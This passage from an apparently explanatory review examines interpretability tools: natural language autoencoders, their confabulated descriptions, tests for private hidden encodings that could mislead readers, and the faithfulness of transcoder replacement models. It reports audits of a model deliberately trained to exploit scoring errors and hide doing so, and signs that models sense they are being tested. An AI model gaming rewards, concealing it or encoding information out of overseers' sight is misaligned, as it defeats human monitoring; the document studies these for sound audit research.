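The verbaliser starts as a copy of the model, which has never received one of its own later activations as an input token, so at first it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start, in which they gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages of text and asked what a language model would need to be thinking about to predict the next words. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these answers from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the answers. This typically gave a variance explained (1 − FVU) of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude saw only the passages, so its descriptions were guesses about the activations.

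The main training then repeats the following steps:

1. The verbaliser writes descriptions of a batch of activations.
2. The reconstructor tries to rebuild each activation from its description.
3. Ordinary regression adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the verbaliser, with −‖h − AR(z)‖² as the reward, so descriptions that led to smaller errors become more likely.

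By the end, the variance explained was between 0.6 and 0.8.

### The loss does not require readable or true text

The loss depends on the text z only through the vector that the reconstructor makes from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the loss doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. Denamganaï (2026) proves a related result in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "mouse" wherever it now writes "rabbit", and vice versa, and the reconstructor switched the words back before using them. Every reconstruction would be the same, so no reconstruction score could detect the switch, but a person reading the text would be misled.

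The text stays readable for other reasons. The warm start trains the verbaliser to write short English paragraphs, and a KL-divergence penalty discourages it from moving far from that style. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even as the variance explained rose.

The verbaliser can also score well by quoting the input. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the layers that produced h, so if it is given the original passage, it can process the text much as the model did and arrive at nearly the same activation. The "explanation" would then be the prompt, and the reconstructor's copy of the model would do all the computation.

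Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see some descriptions that quote sentences from the input, but say that quotation does not dominate. Descriptions are also too short to reproduce the long training texts in full. This limit only partly prevents copying, because an activation may depend mostly on the last few sentences, which could fit in a description.

### Looking for a private code

To test for hidden encoding, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the descriptions before giving them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the variance explained only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictions or cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered it more, but those changes also remove information. They conclude there is little evidence of hidden encoding.

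These tests can catch a code that depends on exact wording or order, but they are weaker against one that depends on content. If the verbaliser always named the wrong king for a certain kind of activation, a French translation would name the same wrong king, and the reconstructor could still use that name.

Another check is to use a reconstructor that never trained with the verbaliser, so it had no chance to learn private conventions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares scores from the two kinds of reconstructor, and Denamganaï made a similar comparison using two NLAs that Anthropic released. For Qwen2.5-7B, an outside reconstructor was no worse than the original at using the descriptions to recognise true statements about a conversation. For Gemma-3-12B, the original reconstructor did better when the statements kept their exact wording, which suggests some private convention.

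### Most of the claims are unsupported

NLA descriptions often contain invented details, called confabulations. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

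Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. One language model checked each claim in a description against the source text. In a separate test, a language model received only the description and chose the text's real continuation from ten candidates.

| Released NLA | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text | Correct continuation chosen |
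|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

The first column may overstate how much is false, because a correct claim about what the model plans to write next might have no support in the text so far. But many errors are plain. One passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The description still conveys that the passage gives someone's real name, and the invented surnames resemble the true one, so text like this could help a reconstructor while misinforming a reader.

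Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time to test what the false ones contribute. Removing true claims increased the reconstruction error more than removing false ones, and removing false but relevant claims increased it more than removing unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy. Even so, the rate of false claims in the Claude models stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, confabulation and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

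The warm start also has a lasting effect. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which an NLA that started out making implausible claims reached nearly the same reconstruction score as a standard one, although only about a tenth as many of its claims were plausible. Two NLAs with very different accuracy can therefore have almost the same score. Lek and colleagues add that in the same study even the standard NLA's claims became less plausible during training.

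Lek and colleagues tried to improve the reward. The best single guess at an activation depends only on the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation could point north, south, east or west. Narrowing this to east or west is informative, but those two directions also average to zero, so the best achievable error doesn't change. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy version of the activation and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. It kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in confabulation, though Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still reward unsupported wording.

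### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions have a causal connection to what the model does. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually followed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break between them, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and passed both versions through the reconstructor to get the difference

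Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

They then added a scaled copy of Δ to the model's activation at the line break. With a large enough scale, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA at another layer.

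Adding Δ might just make the word "mouse" more likely everywhere. A different experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalised. The resulting vector increased the share of odd answers more effectively than a random vector did, even though the edit didn't mention the desired answer.

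Both experiments show that the reconstructor can turn words into vectors that affect the model in sensible ways. They are weaker evidence that the verbaliser described the original activation correctly, because a researcher could write both texts by hand and still get a useful Δ. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes a similar objection to the second experiment. The model may respond to the vector as it would to a prompt that said even numbers were penalised, so its response does not establish that the original activation was a belief about rewards.

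### Identifying an activation without explaining it

The same paper argues more generally that reconstruction tests only whether a description picks out the right activation. In one of its examples, a description lists words the activation responds to, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then adds that the model has decided to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the words. If so, deleting the claim about the decision wouldn't change the score, and a false account of the activation's purpose could score just as well if it led to a similar vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' deletion test doesn't settle this, because it covered only claims about the input text.

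Denamganaï's experiments support the distinction. He had a language model rank several short accounts of a conversation, one true and the others with one or two details changed. On his scale, 0% is the result with mismatched evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking. The model scored 92–100% with the full conversation, but with only the NLA description it scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. Descriptions were much better for telling which of several different conversations an activation came from, scoring 58–74% for Qwen across the methods he tried.

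He also tested a claim about the model's own processing, that a hint in the prompt had caused its answer to a multiple-choice question. He could check this by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe found the information in the activation, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and methods that relied on them recovered little of it. This is stronger evidence against the descriptions than the test with altered details, because the probe shows that the activation contained the information they left out.

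### What NLAs contribute to audits

An unreliable description can still help an investigator decide where to look. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions mentioned the language long before the model began to use it, which led researchers to suspect a fault in the training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples confirmed the suspicion independently, so the finding doesn't depend on whether the NLA described the activations accurately.

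Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a version of Haiku 3.5 deliberately trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide doing so. Its training data included documents about a fictional study of these errors. An AI agent with an NLA could discover the cause of the behavior without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help.

This success may depend partly on knowledge already in the translator's weights, because both halves of the NLA started as copies of the altered model and so had some information about the fictional study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as the NLA drawing out the model's hidden knowledge. Whether that knowledge came from the activation or from the verbaliser's weights may not matter to an auditor, but it matters to anyone who wants to explain the activation. The activation must make some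 difference, because NLAs at a later layer often mentioned particular errors but did not mention the scoring system.

Auditors have a harder time independently confirming whether a model believes it is being tested. NLA descriptions suggested such a belief in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model's output never mentioned it. The rate was 4% for ordinary coding sessions. When researchers made the test prompts more realistic, the rate on those prompts fell or stayed the same. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that some internal state differs between tests and normal use, but notes that it might represent artificial wording or a familiar exam format instead of a belief.

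Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating NLA descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means. The critical paper replies that auditors often lack other means of checking for hidden goals and strategic deception, which they most want to detect. It proposes that NLAs report what identifies an activation separately from what the activation supposedly does, and that auditors rely on claims about what an activation does only after testing them with an intervention.

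## How much of a model's computation is left unexplained?

A trained natural language autoencoder misses 20–40% of the variance in the activations it describes. Most methods report a figure of this kind, but it doesn't measure how much of the model's computation is left unexplained. A more direct test is to run the model with the method's reconstruction in place of the original activations, without error terms, and measure how much of its ability remains.

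### What the figures for cross-layer transcoders count

Ameisen and colleagues published these results for their largest cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) in March 2025.

| Model | Features in the CLT | Active per token (L0) | Normalised reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

Haiku's CLT had three times as many features as the smaller model's and used more of them on each token, yet its error was almost twice as large. Gao and colleagues had seen a similar trend in the GPT-4 family, where larger models needed larger SAEs to reach the same error with the same number of active features.

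The percentages cover only the outputs of the MLPs, so they leave out attention. They also leave out how errors would build up across layers. The CLT reads the original model's residual stream at every layer, so a mistake at one layer never affects the features at the next.

The full replacement model removes that last protection, because each layer receives the output of the earlier replacements. The 50% agreement mentioned earlier for the 18-layer model comes from this test, in which the attention layers recalculated their patterns from the altered activations.

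Agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher than this figure, since much of it is easy to predict. Ameisen and colleagues sampled prompts at random but kept only those on which the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence.

Their companion study of Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), reports that attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure measures how often they learned something worthwhile from graphs that used error terms and frozen attention. It isn't the share of the computation they explained, and they didn't necessarily explain all of the computation even on those prompts. The diagram for Dallas and Austin described earlier is easy to follow, but about 70% of the influence in it comes from errors or omitted features.

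### Why small errors do so much damage

Errors accumulate from layer to layer. Suppose replacing any one of the 18-layer model's 17 MLPs changed the top token on only 4% of prompts. If these changes were independent, replacing all 17 would leave the top token unchanged on 0.96¹⁷, or about 50%, of prompts. Real errors aren't independent. Later layers may make up for some of them, but may also make them worse, because the CLT was trained only on the original model's activations and now receives altered ones. Ameisen and colleagues call replacing all the MLPs a "hard" evaluation, since one error anywhere can severely degrade the result.

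It is also hard to tell from reconstruction error which information is missing. Within one SAE design, the error can be a good guide to how much worse the model's predictions get. When Gao and colleagues varied only dictionary size, KL divergence and the rise in loss followed reconstruction error along a smooth curve. But the curve differed between designs, and TopK SAEs harmed predictions less than other types with the same error.

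Methods with FVU in the same range can have very different effects on the model's predictions. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison with pruned neurons, the transcoders' FVU fell between those of the corrected neurons with and without a skip connection, but their KL divergence was substantially higher than either's.

A small rise in loss can represent a large drop in capability, because loss falls slowly as training compute increases. Gao and colleagues therefore measured the damage by the compute needed to train a model with the same loss, which gave the 10% figure for GPT-4 mentioned at the start.

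Invented numbers show how the same SAE could score 98.2% on loss recovered. Suppose that GPT-4's loss is 2.00, that it rises to 17.00 when zeros replace the activation, and that it is 2.27 with the SAE in place. Then

loss recovered = (2.27 − 17.00) / (2.00 − 17.00) = 0.982

If a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.27, the SAE has undone the benefit of nine-tenths of the training compute.

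This happened even though all of GPT-4's original MLPs and attention heads were still in place. The SAE was inserted at only one point, five-sixths of the way through the network, where it limited what the remaining layers received. The 10% also doesn't measure how much of the computation was explained, because a model trained with a tenth of the compute has far more than a tenth of the ability.

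### The cost in training data

In the closest recent counterpart, from January 2025, Paulo and Belrose measure damage in training data instead of compute. They looked through the released checkpoints of Pythia 160M, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training, for the one whose loss matched that of the altered model.

The 25% figure mentioned earlier, for a skip transcoder replacing one MLP, comes from this comparison. With an SAE on the residual stream at one layer, the fully trained model was close to a checkpoint that had seen only 10% of the training data. The researchers worked on a single layer because they expected that rewriting every MLP at once would make the model unusable.

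These percentages come from a rough match, because the loss on the test passages did not fall steadily from one checkpoint to the next. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run is also usually worse than a model whose developers planned to stop there, because developers normally reduce the size of the training steps towards the end. The equivalents might be even lower by Gao and colleagues' method.

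A small model such as Pythia 160M may improve very little late in training, so a tiny rise in loss can cancel the benefit of most of its training data. In a related study by Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, skip transcoders with the same number of active latents raised this model's loss by only 0.73%. The 25% figure makes that damage sound much worse than the 0.73% rise does.

### Running a layer on written descriptions

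In all of these tests, the dictionary's own encoder determines which latents are active. In the earlier rewriting experiment, Paulo and Belrose had Llama 3 8B predict this from written descriptions instead. Llama rated how active each latent should be on the last token of a passage, on a scale from 0 to 10. The prediction was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Llama gave each one. Paulo and Belrose then rescaled each latent's predictions to roughly match the distribution of its true activation strengths. TopK kept the 32 largest, and the transcoder's original decoder turned them into an output for the MLP.

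Testing 10,000 passages took 327 million predictions. The original model's loss on these passages was 3.19 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms).

When Paulo and Belrose used written descriptions in place of the encoder for every latent, the model did only about as well as the zero baseline. They also used descriptions for only some of the latents and let the encoder handle the rest. For the latents with the best interpretability scores, this worked slightly better than setting them to zero, whatever share they replaced. For latents chosen at random, it worked worse than setting them to zero. An SAE on the residual stream gave similar results, although they tested it on only 1,000 passages.

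Even this poor result depended on information that was not in the descriptions. An average latent is active on 32 of every 32,768 tokens, so the rescaling step sets about 99.9% of the predictions for that latent to zero. It uses the latent's true activity on 10 million tokens to determine how many predictions to remove. Without rescaling, the model performed about as badly as one that had barely been trained, and replacing even 20% of the latents with their descriptions spoiled its performance.

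The rescaling was also imprecise because it relied on about 10,000 predictions per latent, and an average latent would be active on only about ten of those tokens. In a variant that matched the true distribution more closely, the rewritten model did better than one with the MLP zeroed. The descriptions therefore contain some useful information, but the model can use it only by relying heavily on the original activations.

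Some of the failure may be due to Llama, and a stronger model might make better predictions from the same sentences. But even perfect predictions would leave part of the layer unexplained. The descriptions concern when a latent is active, while its effect on the model comes from the decoder, which has about 25 million trained numbers. The skip connection also contributes, and no description covers it.

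### Replacing 32 MLPs in an image model

*DifFRACT* describes a full-replacement test on FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns random noise into a picture in four steps. The model's first 19 blocks process text and image separately, with an MLP for each, and 38 more process them together. Transcoders replaced both MLPs in 16 of the first 19 blocks, 32 MLPs in all.

The test used 512 prompts and no error terms. The altered model kept the original attention and normalisation layers, which ran normally. The test compared the two models' final compressed images, the arrays of numbers that a decoder turns into pixels, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.78. The altered model's pictures kept the overall layout, object positions and style of the original model's pictures, but differed in textures and small objects.

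If two arrays have the same length, a cosine similarity of 0.78 means that the squared distance between them is 2(1 − 0.78), or 44%, of either one's squared length. The individual transcoders had normalised errors of 4–30% on the image side and about 1% or less on the text side. These errors can't be compared directly with the 44% because they concern different quantities, but they are consistent with modest errors in each layer adding up to a large change in the result.

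FLUX also magnifies small differences. *DifFRACT* reports a second test that made the substitution in one of the four steps at a time, with error terms and frozen attention, which in principle should reproduce the original result exactly. The similarity was 1.000 when the substitution was in the last step but 0.985 when it was in the first, because the later steps amplified tiny rounding errors. Some of the drop to 0.78 may come from the same amplification.

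The similarity figure from the full-replacement test needs a baseline before anyone can call it high or low, though nothing in the test suggests that the prompts were unusually easy. One possible baseline is the similarity when the same 32 MLPs always give their average output. Also, 41 of the original model's 57 blocks were unchanged, which left plenty of room for them to correct errors in the picture. The good layouts are therefore weak evidence that the transcoders captured how the model composes a scene.

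### A 98.7% match in Qwen-3

The highest agreement between a model and its replacement comes from *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbots that store facts between conversations. The paper traces how Qwen-3 models extract a fact (write), decide what to do with it (manage) and use it later to answer a question (read). It measures agreement by comparing each model's most likely next token with that of a replacement model built from transcoders.

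| Model | Same top token | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 98.7% | 0.0004 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 97.3% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 97.3% | 0.0015 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 98.7% | 0.0012 |

Each model received 50 prompts for each of the three operations, so 98.7% is 148 out of 150 and 97.3% is 146. Each prompt ended partway through an answer in a fixed format, and for the manage operation the only valid choices were to add, update, delete or do nothing. Because the prompts were so narrow, a replacement could do well on them and still fail on ordinary text.

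Mao and colleagues do not specify whether this test used error terms or frozen attention. They built their circuits from a local replacement model that had both. With error terms, the two models should agree on every prompt, though rounding could occasionally reverse the order of two nearly equally likely tokens.

Their tools make such a comparison easy to run by accident. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe the software library that the study used. The library groups a model and its transcoders in an object called ReplacementModel, and their example code labels its output before any intervention "original_logits". (Logits are the scores from which a model calculates its next-token probabilities.) Hanna and Ameisen, who used the same library and transcoders, explain how an intervention works. If an analyst changes the feature strengths from z to z′, the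 MLP's output becomes

MLP(x) + D(z′ − z)

where D holds the features' output directions. With no change to the features, the second term is zero and only the original MLP remains. Anyone who ran such an object without an intervention and compared it with the original model would be comparing the model with itself.

There is no proof that the test included error terms, but its results would be hard to reconcile with earlier ones if it didn't. Qwen-3 0.6B has 28 layers, so if errors were independent, each layer's replacement would have to preserve the top token on 99.95% of prompts for all 28 together to preserve it on 98.7%. The KL divergence is also about 500 times smaller than the 0.20 that Lindsey and colleagues reached with GPT-2 transcoders fine-tuned to work without error terms. Easy prompts might account for some of this gap, though probably not all of it.

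In the smallest model, Mao and colleagues found that removing the ten main features for the manage operation changed the probability of the model's answer by 0.259 more than removing random features did. For writing and reading, the differences were only 0.004 and 0.012. They conclude that small models can make decisions about stored facts before they have detectable circuits for extracting or using those facts, and they cite the 98.7% agreement to rule out poor transcoders as the reason the circuits weren't found. But if error terms produced that agreement, it can't rule out poor transcoders, because the missing circuits could be in the error terms.

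### What each study replaced and kept

None of these tests replaced attention. OpenMOSS's complete replacement models also replace attention, but Neuronpedia's page on them gives no figure for how well Qwen3-1.7B runs on the replacements alone. In the table, the percentages of compute and data are for a less-trained model with the same loss.

| Study and model | What it replaced | What it kept from the original | Result |
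|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, 18-layer model | MLP outputs, scored one layer at a time | The true input to every layer | 11.5% error |
| Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku | MLP outputs, scored one layer at a time | The true input to every layer | 21.7% error |
| Ameisen and colleagues, 18-layer model | All 17 MLPs at once | Attention layers, running normally | Same top token on 50% of prompts, without the easiest ones |
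| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4 | The residual stream at one layer | Every MLP and attention layer | 10% of the compute |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | The residual stream at one layer | Every MLP and attention layer | 10% of the data |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | One MLP | All attention and the other 11 MLPs | 25% of the data |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | One MLP, with written descriptions in place of the transcoder's encoder | The trained decoder and skip connection, the true distribution of strengths, and the other layers | 10–15% of the data, about the same as zeroing the MLP |
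| *DifFRACT*, FLUX.1[schnell] | 32 MLPs in 16 of 57 blocks | Attention and normalisation, running normally, and the other 41 blocks | Cosine similarity of 0.78 |
| Mao and colleagues, Qwen-3 0.6B to 14B | All MLPs, at least nominally | Attention, and possibly error terms and frozen attention patterns | Same top token on 97.3–98.7% of narrow prompts |

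## How can copying be detected?

Rerunning Mao and colleagues' comparison without error terms would show whether those terms produced the 98.7% match. Analysts can also try the method on a network that has learned nothing, compare how the original and its replacement respond to a change, or check whether the explanation contains information its reader can't see.

### Remove the opaque part and score again

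The analyst scores the complete explanation, then removes the opaque part and scores what is left. The analyst can remove it by setting its output to zero (zero ablation) or to its average over many tokens (mean ablation). Suppose that a skip connection's output along one direction always lies between 9 and 11. Setting it to zero gives the later layers a value they have never received, so the loss may rise sharply, even though a constant 10 could keep the loss nearly unchanged. Mean ablation removes only the variation between tokens. Loss recovered also depends on which ablation is used. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that SAEBench measures it against zero ablation, while Makelov and colleagues argue for mean ablation, so scores from the two methods can't be compared directly.

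Any change of that size might do some damage, so the test needs a control vector of the same length. A vector in an arbitrary direction is a poor control. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity, measured by KL divergence, differed by a factor of up to about 70 between directions. SAE errors looked unusually harmful compared with arbitrary directions, until Lee and Heimersheim compared them with differences between real activations instead. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), which studies using SAE features to suppress personal information, raises the opposite worry, that arbitrary directions could do more damage than a feature for unrelated reasons. Its control moves the activation the same distance along the directions of 20 other features from the same dictionary. If the chosen feature were no different from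 these, it would have the largest effect of the 21 only about 5% of the time.

Two opposing distortions can still affect ablation results. Later layers can compensate for the missing part, which makes it look less important than it is. They can also fail because the altered activations are unlike those they normally receive, which makes the part look more important than it is. Both distortions may have affected the ablation results for the subject–verb circuits, and they may not cancel out.

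One partial remedy is to measure FVU at the layer where the removal happens. Neither distortion can affect the result there because no later layer has run yet, but FVU doesn't show how much the model's output depends on what is missing. Another is to train the model or dictionary with the opaque part switched off some of the time, so that removing it later doesn't create conditions unseen in training. It also helps to remove parts together as well as separately, because if two parts carry the same signal, removing either one alone may have no effect, and both will look unnecessary.

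This test works well for error terms and skip connections because they are separate from the features. It misses copying inside the features, such as a pair of dense latents that reproduces one coordinate, unless someone has already identified the latents to remove. It also misses any parts of the original model that the method never replaced, such as the attention layers.

### Run the method on a random network

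A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an explanation of it should not score as well as an explanation of a trained one. If it does, the score is not evidence that the method has found learned computation. The alignment maps that fitted untrained Pythia models failed this test.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Pythia models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with SAEs trained on randomized copies of those models. In some copies, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Other copies kept the trained embeddings or used the weights the model had before training. A language model described 100 features from each SAE and used each description to tell correctly highlighted tokens from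 wrongly highlighted ones. For the largest model, the curves showing how well it did this overlapped between the trained and random versions. Reconstruction scores were also often similar.

The random networks still had some structure for an SAE to describe. A word has the same embedding wherever it appears, and random layers transform it the same way each time in a given context, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word. When Heap and colleagues gave a word a new random embedding at every occurrence, the interpretability scores fell to about chance. They also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. This spread grew with depth in the trained models, while features from the random models tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens. An SAE can therefore describe a random network correctly without describing any learned computation.

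Whether interpretability scores distinguish trained models from random ones depends on the score and the task. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models had relatively low scores, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had found a clear difference between trained and random models. The gap is much larger in chess. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that rebuilding the board from SAE features scored 0.85 for a transformer trained on game records and 0.01 for a random transformer. The researchers had to exclude easy answers, such as pieces still on their starting squares. At an early layer, counting those pieces raised the score from 0.01 to 0.52.

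*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a related control that keeps the trained network and randomises part of the SAE. In one version, each feature's output direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs explained 79% of the variance in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90, and did about as well as ordinary SAEs on a test of editing one fact about a city without changing others.

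However, a limit of 0.8 leaves considerable room to learn. A vector at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 with a completely different direction, which is enough to pass one of the thresholds Shabalin and Piotrowski used to match features to neurons. The encoder was also trained without restriction. When the output directions were completely fixed, variance explained fell to 58% and the editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also reports that SAEs with fixed directions did much worse than trained ones at controlling which person GPT-2 names as the recipient of an object.

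*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) shows how much results can depend on the strictness of the control. On its ablation-based measure, a trained SAE beat an untrained one by a factor of 2.1, but one with partly fixed directions by a factor of only 1.2. The trained encoder accounted for most of the advantage. These results show that scores on some benchmarks barely depend on learned directions, not that SAEs learn nothing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* draws the same limited conclusion, and its experiments did not include transcoders.

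The control is also useful for applications. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) describes a detector that uses SAE features to tell whether a model has been fine-tuned. Detection was just as strong when random directions replaced the trained SAE (a z-score of −16.4, compared with −15.9 for the SAE). The detector works, but its success is no evidence for the SAE's features. The control used only one random dictionary.

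Running a method on a random network can help detect copying by showing whether the method would score just as well on any network. An identity skip connection has a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of zero on both trained and random networks, as does any explanation that includes its error term. But the test can't show which part of an explanation is opaque. It also doesn't work with every score. For example, loss recovered is uninformative on a random network because the network predicts text so badly.

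### Change something and compare

A replacement that uses the same mechanism as the original should respond the same way to changes. To test this, the analyst makes the same change in both, subtracts each one's unchanged run from its changed run, and compares the differences.

Ameisen and colleagues perturbed their 18-layer model and its local replacement model in the same way and compared the responses. At one token, they added a random direction, added the direction that a feature reads, or changed an earlier feature. They kept the error terms constant and froze attention in both models. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity would have the same error, since 2(1 − 0.8) = 0.4. Across layers and kinds of change, the similarity ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8.

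The gap grew with depth. The direction of the response drifted gradually, but its size could become very inaccurate, especially with larger dictionaries. Larger CLTs reconstruct activations better, so reconstruction and this test can rank dictionaries differently. Attention was frozen on both sides, so the test did not cover it.

Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every feature on 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features in the original model and the influence that the graphs predicted. Some of this agreement is nearly automatic. If feature A has a direct edge to feature B, inhibiting A will almost always reduce B when attention is frozen, because the edge and the experiment use the same weights. It is more informative to test whether a feature C further along responds as the graph predicts. In their case studies, they usually changed several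 features at once and chose the layer where the intervention had the largest effect, so those successes are weaker evidence than a correct prediction fixed in advance.

Observing an intervention's effects in the original model helps detect copying. When researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones in the Dallas example, Haiku itself answered "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that this keeps the check partly independent of the transcoder, since a misleading transcoder would tend to predict effects that never appear. A predicted effect can still appear without the predicted mechanism. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reproduced the pattern of Anthropic's results from intervening on a poem's line break in open models, but found no features for the planned rhyme at the line break.

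Any live copy passes the basic test, as the identity skip connection does, so the analyst has to repeat the test with the skip connection held at its old value. If the agreement disappears, it came from the skip connection, not the features.

### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

The same comparison catches false mechanisms, such as Olah's memorised feature. A false mechanism can fit all the training data, but a change creates a situation that the data did not cover.

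*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* presents a case where the true mechanism is known. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR means that exactly one of the two is 1. Four neurons in the first layer work out the two XORs:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

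One neuron in the second layer then computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1). Each true XOR adds 1 to the sum, so the output is 1 only if both XORs are true.

A CLT trained on all 16 inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each activated on one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote the final output directly. Per-layer transcoders preserved the two-step computation. Erasing e and f after the first layer reduces the original network's output to 0, but the CLT's shortcut still gives 1.

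The training objective rewards this shortcut. A first-layer feature that is already active can write to later layers with little extra penalty, whereas a second-layer feature adds to the number of active features. Anthropic's penalty depends on the size of what a feature writes, but it treats the outputs to all layers as one long vector. Writing a vector of length 1 to each of four layers therefore counts as √4, or 2, instead of 4.

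Evidence from real models is less direct. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in all layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers studied how the model predicts the word "sell" in the MIT software licence. Per-layer transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, and weakening them changed the prediction to "selling", both in this licence and in an invented one. The CLT had no such features, and its graph looked like pure memorisation. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know the true circuit, so the CLT could be right about the licence.

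One reader wanted to see inputs on which the CLT and the toy network give different outputs, since he cares about faithfulness only when a circuit makes wrong predictions in new situations. The researchers replied that two different algorithms can agree on every input, as two methods of multiplication do. That is true, but intervening on the intermediate steps would still distinguish them. Another reader thought the licence example might show only that this CLT had missed a feature. A third had trained CLTs for Qwen 3 with a separate penalty for each layer's output, and saw little change in how active features were distributed. This informal result suggests that the √4 discount is not the main cause, though the low penalty for reusing an active feature could still be.

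Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a similar problem. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder's graph did not show this loop, so the graph would be unfaithful if the original model has the loop too.

### Check whether the explanation encodes the answer

An explanation can also encode the answer in its form. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) describes this problem in methods that train two networks together: a selector, which picks a few parts of the input as the explanation, and a predictor, which guesses the label from those parts alone. Accurate guesses are supposed to show that the selector chose the important parts.

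Suppose the selector reads a film review and picks the first word if the review is positive and the last word if it is negative. The predictor learns that a first word means "positive", and it is always right, even if the word is "The". The selector has classified the review and passed on the answer through its choice of position.

Jethani and colleagues' remedy was to score explanations with a separate predictor that had learned from randomly chosen parts of the input. It has no private convention with the selector, so "The" tells it almost nothing. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, later gave a general definition. An explanation encodes if, for some set S of inputs with values x_S,

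P(label | x_S, the explanation selected S) ≠ P(label | x_S)

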